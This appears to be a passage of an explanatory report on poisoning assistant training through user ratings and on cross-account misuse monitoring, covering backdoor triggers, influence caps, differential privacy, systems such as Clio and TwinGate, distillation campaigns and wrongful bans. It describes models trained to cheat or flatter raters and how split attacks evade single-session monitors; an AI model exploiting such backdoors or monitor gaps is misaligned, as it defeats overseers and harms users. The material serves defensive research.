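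A provider that tested the 5,000 lists separately would therefore find nothing wrong. It has to test a model trained on the whole mixture, and even then it may not think to try the name Michael. The researchers also tested harmful behaviour, using examples of a model cheating on its tasks. Adding clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers when the trigger was present from 6.7% to 15.7%.

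Clarke and colleagues trained small models to imitate complete answers, using poisoned data they created themselves. Nobody has shown that users can produce this effect with votes. But conversations naturally contain names and phrases that occur for only one user, which is the kind of contrast the effect depends on. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the names from all the examples. Filters that remove names to protect privacy may therefore also remove some triggers, though an attacker could use an ordinary phrase instead.

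### Limits that don't depend on spotting bad data

Because screening can miss examples, a provider also needs limits that apply to every user. If 100,000 people rate a behaviour and the provider keeps each person's total between −1 and +1, one user who switches from −1 to +1 moves the average by 2/100,000, or 0.00002. Ten coordinated accounts can move it by 0.0002.

A cap protects much less when few people rate a subject. If only 50 users have rated answers about a small company, ten coordinated accounts can move the average by 10 × 2/50 = 0.4. If nobody else has asked about the company, those accounts alone determine the result. The provider could refuse to train on a subject until enough independent users have rated it, but would first have to decide which conversations are about the same subject and which accounts belong to the same person.

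Robust averaging is another way to reduce the effect of extreme values. The median, the middle value when the provider sorts all the ratings, is −0.1 in the flattery example, whether the 2% give +10 or +1,000. A trimmed mean discards, for instance, the highest and lowest 5% of ratings and averages the rest, which also gives −0.1. The median does not reflect how strongly people feel, so a provider using it would adopt a change that 51% of users slightly like even if it causes serious problems for the other 49%. A trimmed mean reflects the strength of the ratings it keeps, but it excludes the most extreme ones even if they are sincere. Neither method helps when the model shows a behaviour only to the people who reward it, because only those people rate it.

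A provider can also delay the release, which gives people more time to examine the new model than Cursor's five-hour cycle allows. But the GPT-4o update shows that more time helps little if nobody tests for the right problem, or if the company releases the model despite its testers' doubts. OpenAI plans to add an optional "alpha" phase to some releases, in which volunteers try a model early and give feedback. Releasing a model to 1% of users first would also expose fewer people to a fault, although a test of that size might include few of the users the model has learned to target.

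Reinstalling an earlier version helps only once the provider has noticed the fault. OpenAI noticed its problem within two days, but a backdoor that only its creator knows how to trigger might remain for months. A rollback also cannot undo decisions people made on the model's advice. And if the provider trains the replacement on the same ratings with the same reward, the fault can return.

### Differential privacy as a limit on influence

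User-level differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect any result of training. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, define it as follows. Let *D* and *D′* be two collections of data that differ only in what one user contributed, and let M be the training procedure, which includes some randomness. Then for every set *O* of possible results,

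Pr[M(*D*) ∈ *O*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(*D′*) ∈ *O*] + δ.

ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the limit, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which it fails. Suppose ε is 1 and δ is negligible. If the new model would have a 1% chance of recommending a certain investment fund without user A's data, then with A's data the chance is at most e × 1%, or about 2.7%. The limit holds whatever A writes or rates, and the provider does not have to know that A is malicious.

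If ε and δ are both 0, A's data has no effect on the result, as noninterference requires. But no other user's data has any effect either, so the model cannot learn from anyone. A provider has to choose a value above 0, and the limit weakens quickly as ε grows. At ε = 8, the factor for a single user is about 3,000.

The guarantee weakens just as quickly if one person controls several accounts. With ε = 1, each account can multiply the probability by up to e, so ten coordinated accounts can multiply it by up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. In the investment fund example, 22,000 × 1% is far above 100%, so the formula no longer rules anything out. The accounts' actual influence may be much smaller, because a cap may still limit them to a tiny part of an average, but differential privacy no longer provides a useful guarantee about the model. To limit all ten accounts together to a factor of e, the provider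 would need ε = 0.1 for each, which typically requires about ten times as much random noise.

The same calculation shows why the limit has to cover all of a user's ratings together, not each one separately. One simple way to protect ratings is to flip some of them at random. With ε = 1 and one rating per user, the software keeps the true rating 73% of the time. If each user sends ten ratings and the total limit stays the same, it can keep each true rating only 52.5% of the time. With 100 ratings, the figure is 50.25%, which is almost the same as choosing each rating at random.

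Zhang and colleagues developed a better method, which averages the changes to the model from each user's ratings separately, then removes outliers and adds noise to the combined result. Its error shrinks as each user contributes more ratings, whereas the error from random flipping grows. In tests on summarising text and writing with a particular sentiment, it did better than other methods with the same kind of protection. However, they also proved that any method with this guarantee has a minimum error that grows as ε gets smaller.

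Their version protects only the ratings and treats the prompts and answers as public. That may be reasonable for paid reviewers who rate answers to prepared questions, but not for private chats. It also lets an attacker choose what the prompts are about, which was an important part of the attack in *LLM Hypnosis*.

Privacy noise can make some attacks stronger. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) compares attacks that change ratings before and after the software adds the noise. With ε = 1, random flipping shrinks the average rating to 46% of its true size, so the provider has to correct it by multiplying by about 2.2. After this correction, a false rating that went through the flipping has its normal influence, but one that an attacker inserted after the flipping counts about 2.2 times as much. The provider therefore has to secure the ratings both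 before and after adding the noise.

Differential privacy also does little to limit the influence of a large group of sincere users. In a service with a million users, 2% is 20,000 people, and a provider that wants to learn from its users at all has to let a group that size affect the model. To prevent the model from exploiting such a group, the provider would have to judge separately which answers are harmful.

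### Minorities with legitimate needs

Limits on influence affect ten people with an unusual problem in the same way as a fraudster's ten accounts. Suppose 300 of 100,000 users are blind and want the assistant to write paragraphs instead of tables, because their screen readers handle tables badly. They rate this change +1, and everyone else rates it −0.1. The average is 0.003 − 0.0997, or about −0.097, so the change fails. It would also fail if the median were used, because the median is −0.1 however the 300 users rate the change.

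This objection is strong if ratings are the only way to change the assistant. But OpenAI said after withdrawing the GPT-4o update that a single default cannot capture every preference. A setting or a note in each person's memory would give the 300 users what they need without changing the shared model or taking tables away from everyone else, and they could see and correct that setting or note. The provider should still apply the same safety rules to everyone, because otherwise the assistant could again learn to give harmful advice to the people who reward it.

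Some minority needs require a change for everyone. If the assistant gives the wrong dose of a medicine for a rare disease, 40 patients may notice the mistake while millions of users never ask about it. The provider can ask a doctor to check the patients' reports and then write correct training examples itself. It should not decide by how many users report the mistake. An attacker can send false reports too, but they would have to pass the same check, however many accounts they came from.

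A provider can also examine a small group's ratings separately. If each of the 300 blind users gives one rating between −1 and +1, adding enough noise for ε = 1 typically changes their average by only about 0.007. In a group of ten, the noise typically changes the average by 0.2, which could hide a real problem. Ten false accounts among the 300 could move the average by 0.067, so the provider should use the average to decide what to investigate rather than train on it directly.

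These alternatives still miss people who have a problem the provider does not know about and do not report it. An early test with volunteers could find some of them, but only if the provider recruits people from small groups as well as enthusiasts who want to try the newest model.

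## How misuse is detected across accounts

An attacker can divide a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts and give each part to a different account. To detect this kind of misuse, a provider has to know which accounts belong to the same person, as it does when it caps each user's influence on training. In cross-account monitoring, the provider combines evidence from many sessions or accounts to find such tasks.

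### Why one session reveals too little

Most monitors are language models or smaller classifiers that read one session and rate how suspicious it is. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested such a monitor, based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, against automated attacks on cybersecurity exercises. The monitor caught nearly all attacks that took place entirely in one conversation, even when the attacker had divided them into steps. It caught about 20% of attacks when separate accounts carried out the steps.

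A better classifier solves only part of the problem. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) tested Llama Guard, Meta's model for classifying prompts as safe or unsafe. It measured AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. Llama Guard scored 0.71 on jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model into breaking its rules, but only 0.60 on the parts of divided tasks. Training on examples of the same attacks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable, because a student and an attacker can ask the same question about how websites store passwords.

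### Combining weak evidence

Suppose the odds that a group of accounts is carrying out an attack are one in a million before the provider reads anything. The provider then reads a transcript that is three times likelier under an attack than under normal use. This number is the transcript's likelihood ratio, and each new transcript multiplies the odds by its own ratio:

odds after *n* transcripts = prior odds × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ.

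After one transcript, the odds of an attack are 3 in a million. If the provider banned everyone with such a transcript, it would ban about 333,000 innocent people for each attacker. An attack becomes more likely than not at the thirteenth transcript, when the odds reach 1.6 to 1. Twenty transcripts multiply the starting odds by 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, which makes them about 3,500 to 1 in favour of an attack.

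This calculation is correct only if the transcripts belong together. If ten of the twenty come from strangers, only the other ten count, and 3¹⁰ is 59,049. The true odds are about 0.06 to 1, so an attack is still unlikely. Software that doesn't detect the mistake will still report odds of 3,500 to 1 and flag the strangers too.

The transcripts also have to be independent. Suppose twenty students are working through the same security exercise. Their transcripts look odd for the same reason, so each one after the first adds hardly any evidence. If the twenty transcripts provide only as much evidence as five independent ones, the odds are 3⁵ in a million, or about 1 in 4,000.

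Software that chooses its own groups can also make ordinary transcripts look like an attack. Suppose the ratio of three comes from a sign that appears in 60% of attack transcripts and 20% of ordinary ones. Among 1,000 ordinary transcripts, about 200 will contain the sign, so the software will always find twenty that do and calculate odds of 3,500 to 1. A fair calculation also counts the group's transcripts without the sign. Each of these halves the odds, because the sign is missing from 40% of attack transcripts and 80% of ordinary ones.

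The software will find coincidences if it checks enough groups, even if it chooses them fairly. Evidence that favours an attack by 1,000 to 1 can arise by chance in up to one innocent group in 1,000. A provider that checks 100,000 groups a day could get up to 100 false alarms a day.

These problems are hard to avoid when software groups transcripts by their content, as the systems below do. Students with the same homework write similar prompts, so their transcripts are grouped together. The software may then treat the similarity as evidence of coordination, even though it grouped the transcripts because they were similar.

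### Clio and the search for patterns afterwards

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to find patterns in large numbers of conversations. The system has been called Anthropic Insights since August 24, 2026, according to Anthropic's web page *Clio* (2024).

Suppose a user asks for search keywords for a page about garden sheds. A model reads the conversation and records features that Tamkin and colleagues call facets. These might include the language, the number of messages and a one-sentence summary of the task. The software then turns the summary into an embedding, a list of numbers like those used to search an assistant's memory, so that similar tasks get similar lists.

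Next, a method called k-means divides the summaries into a chosen number of clusters. It starts with that many centres and assigns each summary to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its members and repeats both steps until the clusters stop changing. Claude reads a sample of summaries from each cluster and writes a title and description for it. The software then arranges the clusters under broader headings, so an analyst can start with "writing" and work down to a narrower topic such as search keywords. Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at $48.81 for 100,000 conversations.

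Clio was tested for accuracy on 19,476 artificial chats, generated in several languages on known topics. It put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

This test shows that Clio can tell what a conversation is about, but a safety team also needs to know whether anyone did something wrong. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the accuracy tests did not cover judgements of a model's behaviour or a user's emotions. Cluster descriptions also tend to sound worse than the typical conversation in the cluster, partly because Claude's instructions slightly favour clusters that clearly describe harm. About 3% of conversations do not clearly fit their cluster's description, and two runs on the same data produce different clusters. A cluster's title is therefore a reason to investigate its conversations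 rather than evidence of wrongdoing in them, and Anthropic says it does not act automatically on clusters alone.

When Anthropic uses the system for research, several measures protect privacy. Claude leaves private details out of the summaries and cluster descriptions. The software discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any whose description still contains private information. In a test on 5,000 real conversations, no private information remained in the final clusters. In 2026, specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from clusters that Anthropic was about to publish. They could not identify anyone, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source tool. Tamkin and colleagues could not offer a mathematical guarantee of privacy, such as differential privacy, because the descriptions are free text.

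The privacy tests provide much less evidence about Clio's use against misuse, because for safety work Anthropic drops the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. It would be hard to find attackers otherwise. A minimum of 50 accounts per cluster, for example, would hide a network of 20.

In late September 2024, Clio found a large cluster of requests from many accounts for search keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Staff examined the accounts, concluded that they were automated and coordinated to produce search-engine spam, and removed them. The investigation was necessary because a popular marketing course could also lead many people to ask for keywords on one topic.

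Clio looks for patterns across conversations, so Anthropic needs other monitors to catch a single conversation about an extremely dangerous subject. Clio also analyzes conversations only after they have taken place, and staff then need time to review the clusters. This may be soon enough to stop a spam business, but it may be too late to prevent data theft.

### Checking requests as they arrive

To stop an attack in progress, a monitor must judge each request before the assistant carries it out, so it cannot regroup all earlier conversations every time. With a million stored transcripts, there are about 500 billion pairs to compare, and checking only the new request against each transcript would still take a million comparisons. The 2026 monitor by Brown and colleagues instead compares the request with the centres of existing clusters, of which there might be 10,000.

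A standard monitor first gives the request and its session a suspicion score from 0 to 1, and another model turns the text into an embedding. The request joins the nearest cluster if it is similar enough, which shifts the cluster's centre slightly, and otherwise starts a new cluster. Each cluster keeps a list of suspicious entries from any account, without duplicates.

Most requests need no further checks. The software calls on a second language model if the request itself has a high score that is still too low for an outright refusal. It also does so if the cluster's *k* highest scores add up to more than a threshold θ:

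*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₖ > θ.

With *k* = 5 and θ = 2.5, for instance, five entries that each score 0.55 total 2.75 and trigger a review, although none is alarming alone. Adding scores resembles multiplying odds, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. But these scores are a model's ratings rather than measured likelihood ratios, so Brown and colleagues had to set the thresholds by trial on separate data.

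The second model reads the most suspicious entries together and allows or refuses the new request. Its instructions are to give more weight to evidence from several sessions than to repetition within one, and not to refuse merely because someone mentions a software vulnerability. At this step, the monitor could recognise a class of students if the transcripts contain enough clues.

Brown and colleagues hid 50 attacks among recorded sessions of coding agents and web assistants, with 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

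| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One session at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One session at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, a less strict setting caught 85% of attacks and refused something in 4.3% of harmless conversations. The single-session monitor would have needed a false alarm rate of 9% to catch as many. The slowest detections came after about 25 harmful steps instead of 37. The extra delay was negligible for about 99% of requests, but the rest could take noticeably longer because they had to wait for the second model.

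Brown and colleagues found that the advantage over a standard monitor narrows as the amount of harmless traffic becomes very large. The table shows that both monitors caught fewer attacks at the higher level of traffic, but it doesn't clearly show the narrowing because the false alarm rates differ between the two levels.

A real service probably has far more harmless traffic than these tests did. If one conversation in a million belonged to an attack, a false alarm rate of 1.47% would mean interrupting about 14,700 harmless conversations for each harmful one. A provider could still use the monitor to choose which conversations to examine more closely, but would need a much lower false alarm rate before using it to refuse requests automatically.

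Six testers who knew exactly how the monitor worked attacked successive versions for two months. They found that related requests were sometimes split between neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review, and that ambiguous entries stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. Brown and colleagues changed the monitor to consult several related clusters and show the second model only the most suspicious distinct entries.

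The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers tried variants of the same prompt from different accounts. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity accumulated across sessions, but a longer history within one conversation soon stopped improving detection. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker may still complete part of a task.

### Three other tests of monitors with memory

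In the 2025 benchmark, Brown and colleagues assumed that the provider could link all of a person's requests to one account. For each simulated user, their monitor kept up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts and had a language model judge them together. The larger Llama-3-70B benefited much more from this than a version of Llama Guard trained for the task, whose AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Judging prompts together seems to help most when the model can infer how they are related.

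Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, made the opposite assumption, that the provider has no reliable information about who sent a request. They trained a small model to give the parts of one harmful task similar embeddings, even when the parts have no subject in common, and to keep harmless requests away from them. In use, the system compares the new request's embedding *z* with the embedding *z*ⱼ of every earlier request, and refuses the new one if

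max over *j* of (*z* · *z*ⱼ) > τ,

where τ is a similarity threshold. Before this test, a second model checks whether the request nearly repeats an earlier one. If it does, the system copies the earlier decision, which keeps it from refusing a popular harmless question merely because many people ask it.

TwinGate therefore refuses a request after a single match, whereas the 2026 monitor usually collects several signs first. In a test with one version of each harmful task, TwinGate caught 77% of the tasks when it required one match and 51% when it required three. The first refusal came on average at request 2.65 with one match and at request 4.11 with three. But a single match must provide nearly all the evidence, so the trained measure of similarity has to be very reliable.

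*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, by Azarafrooz (2026) of the security company Intrinsec AI, introduced CSTM-Bench, a set of simulated attacks that each span several sessions with a company's AI agent. The benchmark also includes harmless work that resembles an attack, such as a long series of routine approvals followed by another approval request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same events in three ways, reading either each session separately, the complete log, or 50 fragments that other software had selected as the most informative.

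| Test | Data | Compared with | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, 2025 | 50 biology questions and some on cybersecurity, with 10 to 400 prompts per simulated user | The same model judging one prompt at a time | AUC of 0.86 instead of 0.71 with Llama-3-70B | No single rate, but more when harmful requests were rarer |
| TwinGate, Sun and colleagues | 3.62 million requests, with over 8,600 harmful aims | Two filters that read single requests and one that reads recent history | About 77% of harmful aims | Under 0.2% of harmless requests, compared with over 10% for the history filter |
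| CSTM-Bench, Azarafrooz | Two sets of 54 scenarios, each with 26 attacks and 28 harmless cases | The same model reading single sessions or the complete log | 19 of 26 attacks in the harder set, compared with 14 and 13 | None of 14 ordinary cases and 3 of 14 attack-like ones |

These false alarm rates measure different things, so TwinGate's can't be compared directly with the others, even though it is by far the lowest. Its 0.2% rate is per request, so false alarms could affect up to 2% of conversations with ten requests. Sun and colleagues also used a safety filter to remove suspicious-looking requests from their harmless data. Their result is therefore weak evidence of how often the system would refuse a toxicologist or a fire investigator, whose honest questions might fail such a filter.

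The other two benchmarks used harder harmless cases. The 2025 benchmark compared prompts derived from dangerous questions with prompts derived from questions on similar subjects that leading models answer freely. In CSTM-Bench, the model raised false alarms in 9 of the 14 harmless cases that resembled attacks when it read sessions separately, 7 when it read the complete log and 3 when it read the selected fragments. With only 14 cases, each false alarm changes the rate by about seven percentage points. Azarafrooz also tested only Claude models.

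Claude missed attacks even though the complete log, which held all the evidence, always fit in its context window. In the easier set, it detected 23 of 26 attacks with the complete log and 25 with the fragments. A provider cannot solve the problem just by giving a model more conversations, because much of detecting misuse is selecting the right ones.

### Linking accounts by payment, network and timing

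The 3,500 to 1 calculation depended on knowing that the twenty transcripts belonged together. A provider can look for evidence of this in account records as well as in the conversations.

A shared payment card is strong evidence that accounts are linked, since strangers seldom use the same one, but a company may pay for 200 employees with one card. A network address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet, is harder to interpret because it may serve one family at home or thousands of people at a university. Timing can also help, for instance if twenty accounts open within the same minute or take turns being active through the night.

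Suppose the odds that two accounts belong to the same person start at 1 to 1,000,000. If one person's accounts share a network address half the time, and unrelated accounts do so once in 50,000 cases, a shared address multiplies the odds by 25,000, making them 1 to 40. A timing pattern that is 100 times more likely for one person's accounts than for strangers' accounts then raises the odds to 2.5 to 1. But students at one university share an address and a timetable, so for them the two signs are not independent and the second should count for less.

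Account records are useful because they don't depend on what people wrote. If twenty accounts are grouped because they share a payment card, suspicious content in their conversations is new evidence, but if the provider grouped them because their content was similar, it risks counting that content twice. A sensible approach is to use content to find possible groups and account records to test whether they are real.

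In the 2025 benchmark, Brown and colleagues point out that each new account takes an attacker effort to create, especially if the provider verifies payment or identity, and that switching between accounts can itself produce unusual patterns. They suggest that providers may want to make disposable accounts harder to create. Sun and colleagues doubt that a provider can rely on account records at all, so they designed TwinGate to work without them. Neither position rules out combining account records with other evidence, and a monitor that relied on only one kind would have no way to check a doubtful link.

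### Why the monitor's records can stay out of the assistant

A cross-account monitor has to store some information about many users' requests. The assistant answering any one user never needs access to that information, only a signal for whether it may continue.

TwinGate keeps the history in a separate database of embeddings and past decisions, and returns only a decision to allow or refuse. The 2026 monitor by Brown and colleagues does give a language model text from several accounts, but this is a second model with its own context window. Its instructions are to return only scores and a decision, and to ignore any commands in the transcripts.

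If the provider put these transcripts in the assistant's context window instead, the assistant might repeat user A's words to user B or follow an instruction A had written. Requests from the whole service would also quickly fill the window, as Sun and colleagues note.

This separation keeps A's text from B, but A's requests can still cause the monitor to refuse B's, as with the retrained fraud filter. A refusal may also suggest to B that someone else has asked for something similar, much as a fast answer from a shared cache can. With Clio, a member of staff reviews the evidence before A's activity leads to any action against B, whereas a real-time monitor can let A's activity affect B within seconds, without human review.

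An attacker could try to fill the monitor's memory with entries that make it refuse other people's harmless requests. Sun and colleagues simulated this with an attacker who knew how TwinGate worked and which harmless requests would come next. The false alarm rate stayed at about 0.2%, because the planted entries were not similar enough to the real requests. TwinGate's own mistakes may be harder to contain. It copies its earlier decision whenever a request nearly repeats an old one, so if it wrongly refuses one person's question, it will also refuse the next person who asks it.

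## What cross-account monitoring has caught, and whom it wrongly flags

The largest networks of accounts that Anthropic has disclosed existed to copy its model through distillation, which means training one model on answers written by another, usually a stronger one. AI companies often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic calls distillation illicit when another company does it covertly, on an industrial scale and without permission. Each request can be harmless by itself, as in an attack divided into parts.

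### Distillation campaigns against Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks.

According to Anthropic, hundreds of coordinated accounts sent Claude tens of thousands of variations of a prompt to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with real data and complete reasoning. A bank could send the same prompt, but Anthropic says the pattern became clear from the volume, the coordination and the focus on one narrow ability.

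Anthropic used network addresses, infrastructure features and request metadata (the technical details that accompany each request) to find out who ran the accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic, and Anthropic traced their metadata to particular researchers at the company. Metadata from Moonshot's accounts matched the public profiles of senior staff. Moonshot's campaign was harder to recognise because it used several types of account.

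Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When a new version of Claude came out, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

In September 2026, Anthropic attributed to Alibaba a much larger campaign of more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second one.

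Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several companies bought access from the same resellers. Evidence that accounts belong to one network may therefore identify a shared reseller but not the customer behind each request.

The average activity per account varied widely between campaigns:

| Company named by Anthropic | Traffic | Accounts | Average per account per day |
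|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Nearly 3 million exchanges on the busiest day | Over 3,500 | About 850 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 requests in 20 days | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot | Almost 300,000 requests in ten days | 5,380 | About 6 |

A daily usage limit might have caught Alibaba's accounts, but Moonshot's accounts were less active on average than many office workers. Anthropic says Moonshot's accounts carried questions from its customers, who thought Moonshot's Kimi model was answering. The investigation therefore exposed the requests of people who had never chosen to use Claude, including an engineer who had sent internal code and working login details from several companies.

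### How much outsiders can check

Anthropic describes the types of evidence it used but has not published the payment records or request data that would let outsiders test its conclusions. It also competes with the companies it accuses, and in its February report it argues for restricting AI chip exports to China.

*Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a sceptical public reaction and notes that Anthropic had not announced any lawsuits. It gives Anthropic's account but quotes no reply from DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax.

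Just Security reports that two other American companies, OpenAI and Google, also disclosed attempts to extract their models' abilities in February. OpenAI published *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* on September 30, and The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) puts the number of accounts at more than 15,000. OpenAI linked part of that campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link.

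The similar reports make it likely that large distillation campaigns took place, but they are weaker evidence for the exact totals or for who inside each accused company knew about them.

### Influence operations

An influence operation tries to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. Outsiders can check more of the evidence in these cases, because the articles and websites are public.

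OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the company banned Russian accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, supposedly a community of experts based in Israel. Fortune (2026) contacted one author listed on the institute's website, who had not known it was using her name. The site also listed experts who had died before the institute existed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* adds that the site listed at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute. The institute maintained that it was a legitimate think tank. These checks support the charge of deception, but the link between the site and Russian ChatGPT users still depends on OpenAI's data.

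In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two more cases, one from Russia and one from Iran. The Russian group's individual conversations were unusually revealing. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the group seems to have used ChatGPT mostly to write reports on its work for unnamed superiors. The reports described a research centre in Latin America that the group apparently controlled through an invented person. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) says that the centre's local employees seem to have worked in good faith, unaware of the Russian connection.

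A reader could probably recognise the deception from one such report, without comparing accounts. But the reports were not reliable evidence of what the group had achieved. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) says the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI looked for outside confirmation. In one case, the operators claimed to have sent Peruvian schools a fake official email asking them to hold events about Ukraine, and OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press.

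Grouping probably mattered more in the Iranian case. A person who asks ChatGPT to polish an article on the US-Iran conflict, or to write to an editor, looks like any freelance journalist. The Iranian accounts did this under seven invented names, and OpenAI found almost 100 published articles by these supposed journalists. OpenAI could see that the seven belonged together and thought the activity looked like the work of a hired commercial company, but it could not identify the company and did not learn who was paying.

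OpenAI had relied on a similar connection to investigate an earlier Chinese operation, which produced short comments for X and long articles for Latin American news sites. OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo says in Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025) that the company could not have linked the comments to the articles without seeing how the operators used AI.

Similar content does not always justify such a link. In a later case, OpenAI found that an X account had posted images already shared by accounts from another operation, but said this was not enough to establish a connection. Anyone can copy a public image, so a matching image is much weaker evidence than a shared payment card.

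Evidence from outside also helped in some investigations. Other companies had seen some of the actors in Anthropic's February cases on their own services.

### Why most flags can be wrong

These cases show that monitoring can find real misuse, but providers publish their successes and seldom report how many innocent people they investigated. That number can be large even if the monitor is accurate, because attackers are rare.

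OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Suppose 12,000 of them are malicious, or one in 100,000. A monitor catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is

precision = *pd* / [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*],

where *p* is the share of users who are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate. The monitor correctly flags 10,800 people and wrongly flags about 120,000, so its precision is about 8%. If the provider banned everyone flagged, it would ban 11 innocent people for each attacker.

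Catching every attacker would raise precision to only 9%. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.001% would raise it to 47%, because nearly all the mistakes come from the huge number of innocent users. The monitors described earlier raised far more false alarms than this example assumes.

### Review in stages

A provider can avoid most wrongful bans by using the first flag only to decide which accounts need a closer look. In this example, software next checks the flagged accounts' records, such as payments and login times. This check keeps 90% of the attackers flagged and clears 98% of the innocent users. Human reviewers then read the remaining cases, where they keep 95% of the attackers flagged and clear 95% of the innocent users.

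| After this stage | Attackers still flagged | Innocent users still flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic monitor | 10,800 | 120,000 | 8% |
| Check of account records | 9,720 | 2,400 | 80% |
| Human review | 9,234 | 120 | 99% |

If each case takes 20 minutes, the reviewers need about 4,000 hours, or a week's work for 100 people. Without the middle stage, they would need almost 44,000 hours. But the middle stage also wrongly clears some attackers, so the provider catches 77% of them instead of 90%.

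The figures assume that each stage uses new evidence, such as a university's confirmation of a researcher's job. Reviewers who see only the transcript that caused the first flag may repeat the monitor's mistake.

Before banning an account, Anthropic may require the user to verify their identity if it detects signs of unauthorised resale or access from an unsupported country. It bans users who fail. Verification is less of a burden than a ban for most honest users, but those without suitable documents can still lose access.

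A broad suspicion can cover a lot of ordinary activity. When Anthropic examined 30 days of use associated with institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. It banned some accounts whose work on toxins concerned it, but it banned them for breaking its rules on supported countries. The number of bans therefore does not measure how often a provider proved that someone was doing dangerous work.

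### When suspicion spreads between accounts

Banning a whole network makes it harder for an attacker to continue with the accounts that remain. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese article about OpenAI's defences against distillation, reports that the company bans entire networks, removing thousands or even tens of thousands of accounts a week. If 1% of 20,000 accounts banned in a week belonged to innocent people, 200 of the bans would be wrongful.

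Mistakes become more likely when the provider follows a chain of links between accounts. Account A may share a card with B, B a device with C, and C a network address with D. If each link correctly identifies a common operator 95% of the time and errors are independent, all the links in a five-link chain are correct only 77% of the time. A provider can reduce this risk by requiring separate evidence against each account before banning it.

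Resellers make it harder to tell which customer did what. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. In a case from Anthropic's September report, a single account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, and its operator logged in through proxies shared with accounts that Anthropic had already banned. One customer used it to write a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. If Anthropic had treated the account as one person, it would have attributed the virus research to the other customers as well.

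### The bans of November 2026

In early November 2026, many ChatGPT users reported that OpenAI had closed their accounts without warning. Some paid $200 a month, and some lost access to their chat history and work, according to *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026), from the Chinese business news site 每经网. OpenAI's support team told users to appeal through the link in their ban notice, or through an official form if they hadn't received one. The team did not explain the closures, and OpenAI did not say publicly how many accounts it had closed.

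*突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (机器之心, 2026) reports that many of the affected accounts had shared subscriptions, resold access or used proxies. Around November 2, OpenAI had also begun to limit how many paid accounts could use the same device or payment card. But some users said they had done none of these things. *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (杨, 2026) reports that many of those who said they had followed the rules believed the system had linked them to banned accounts.

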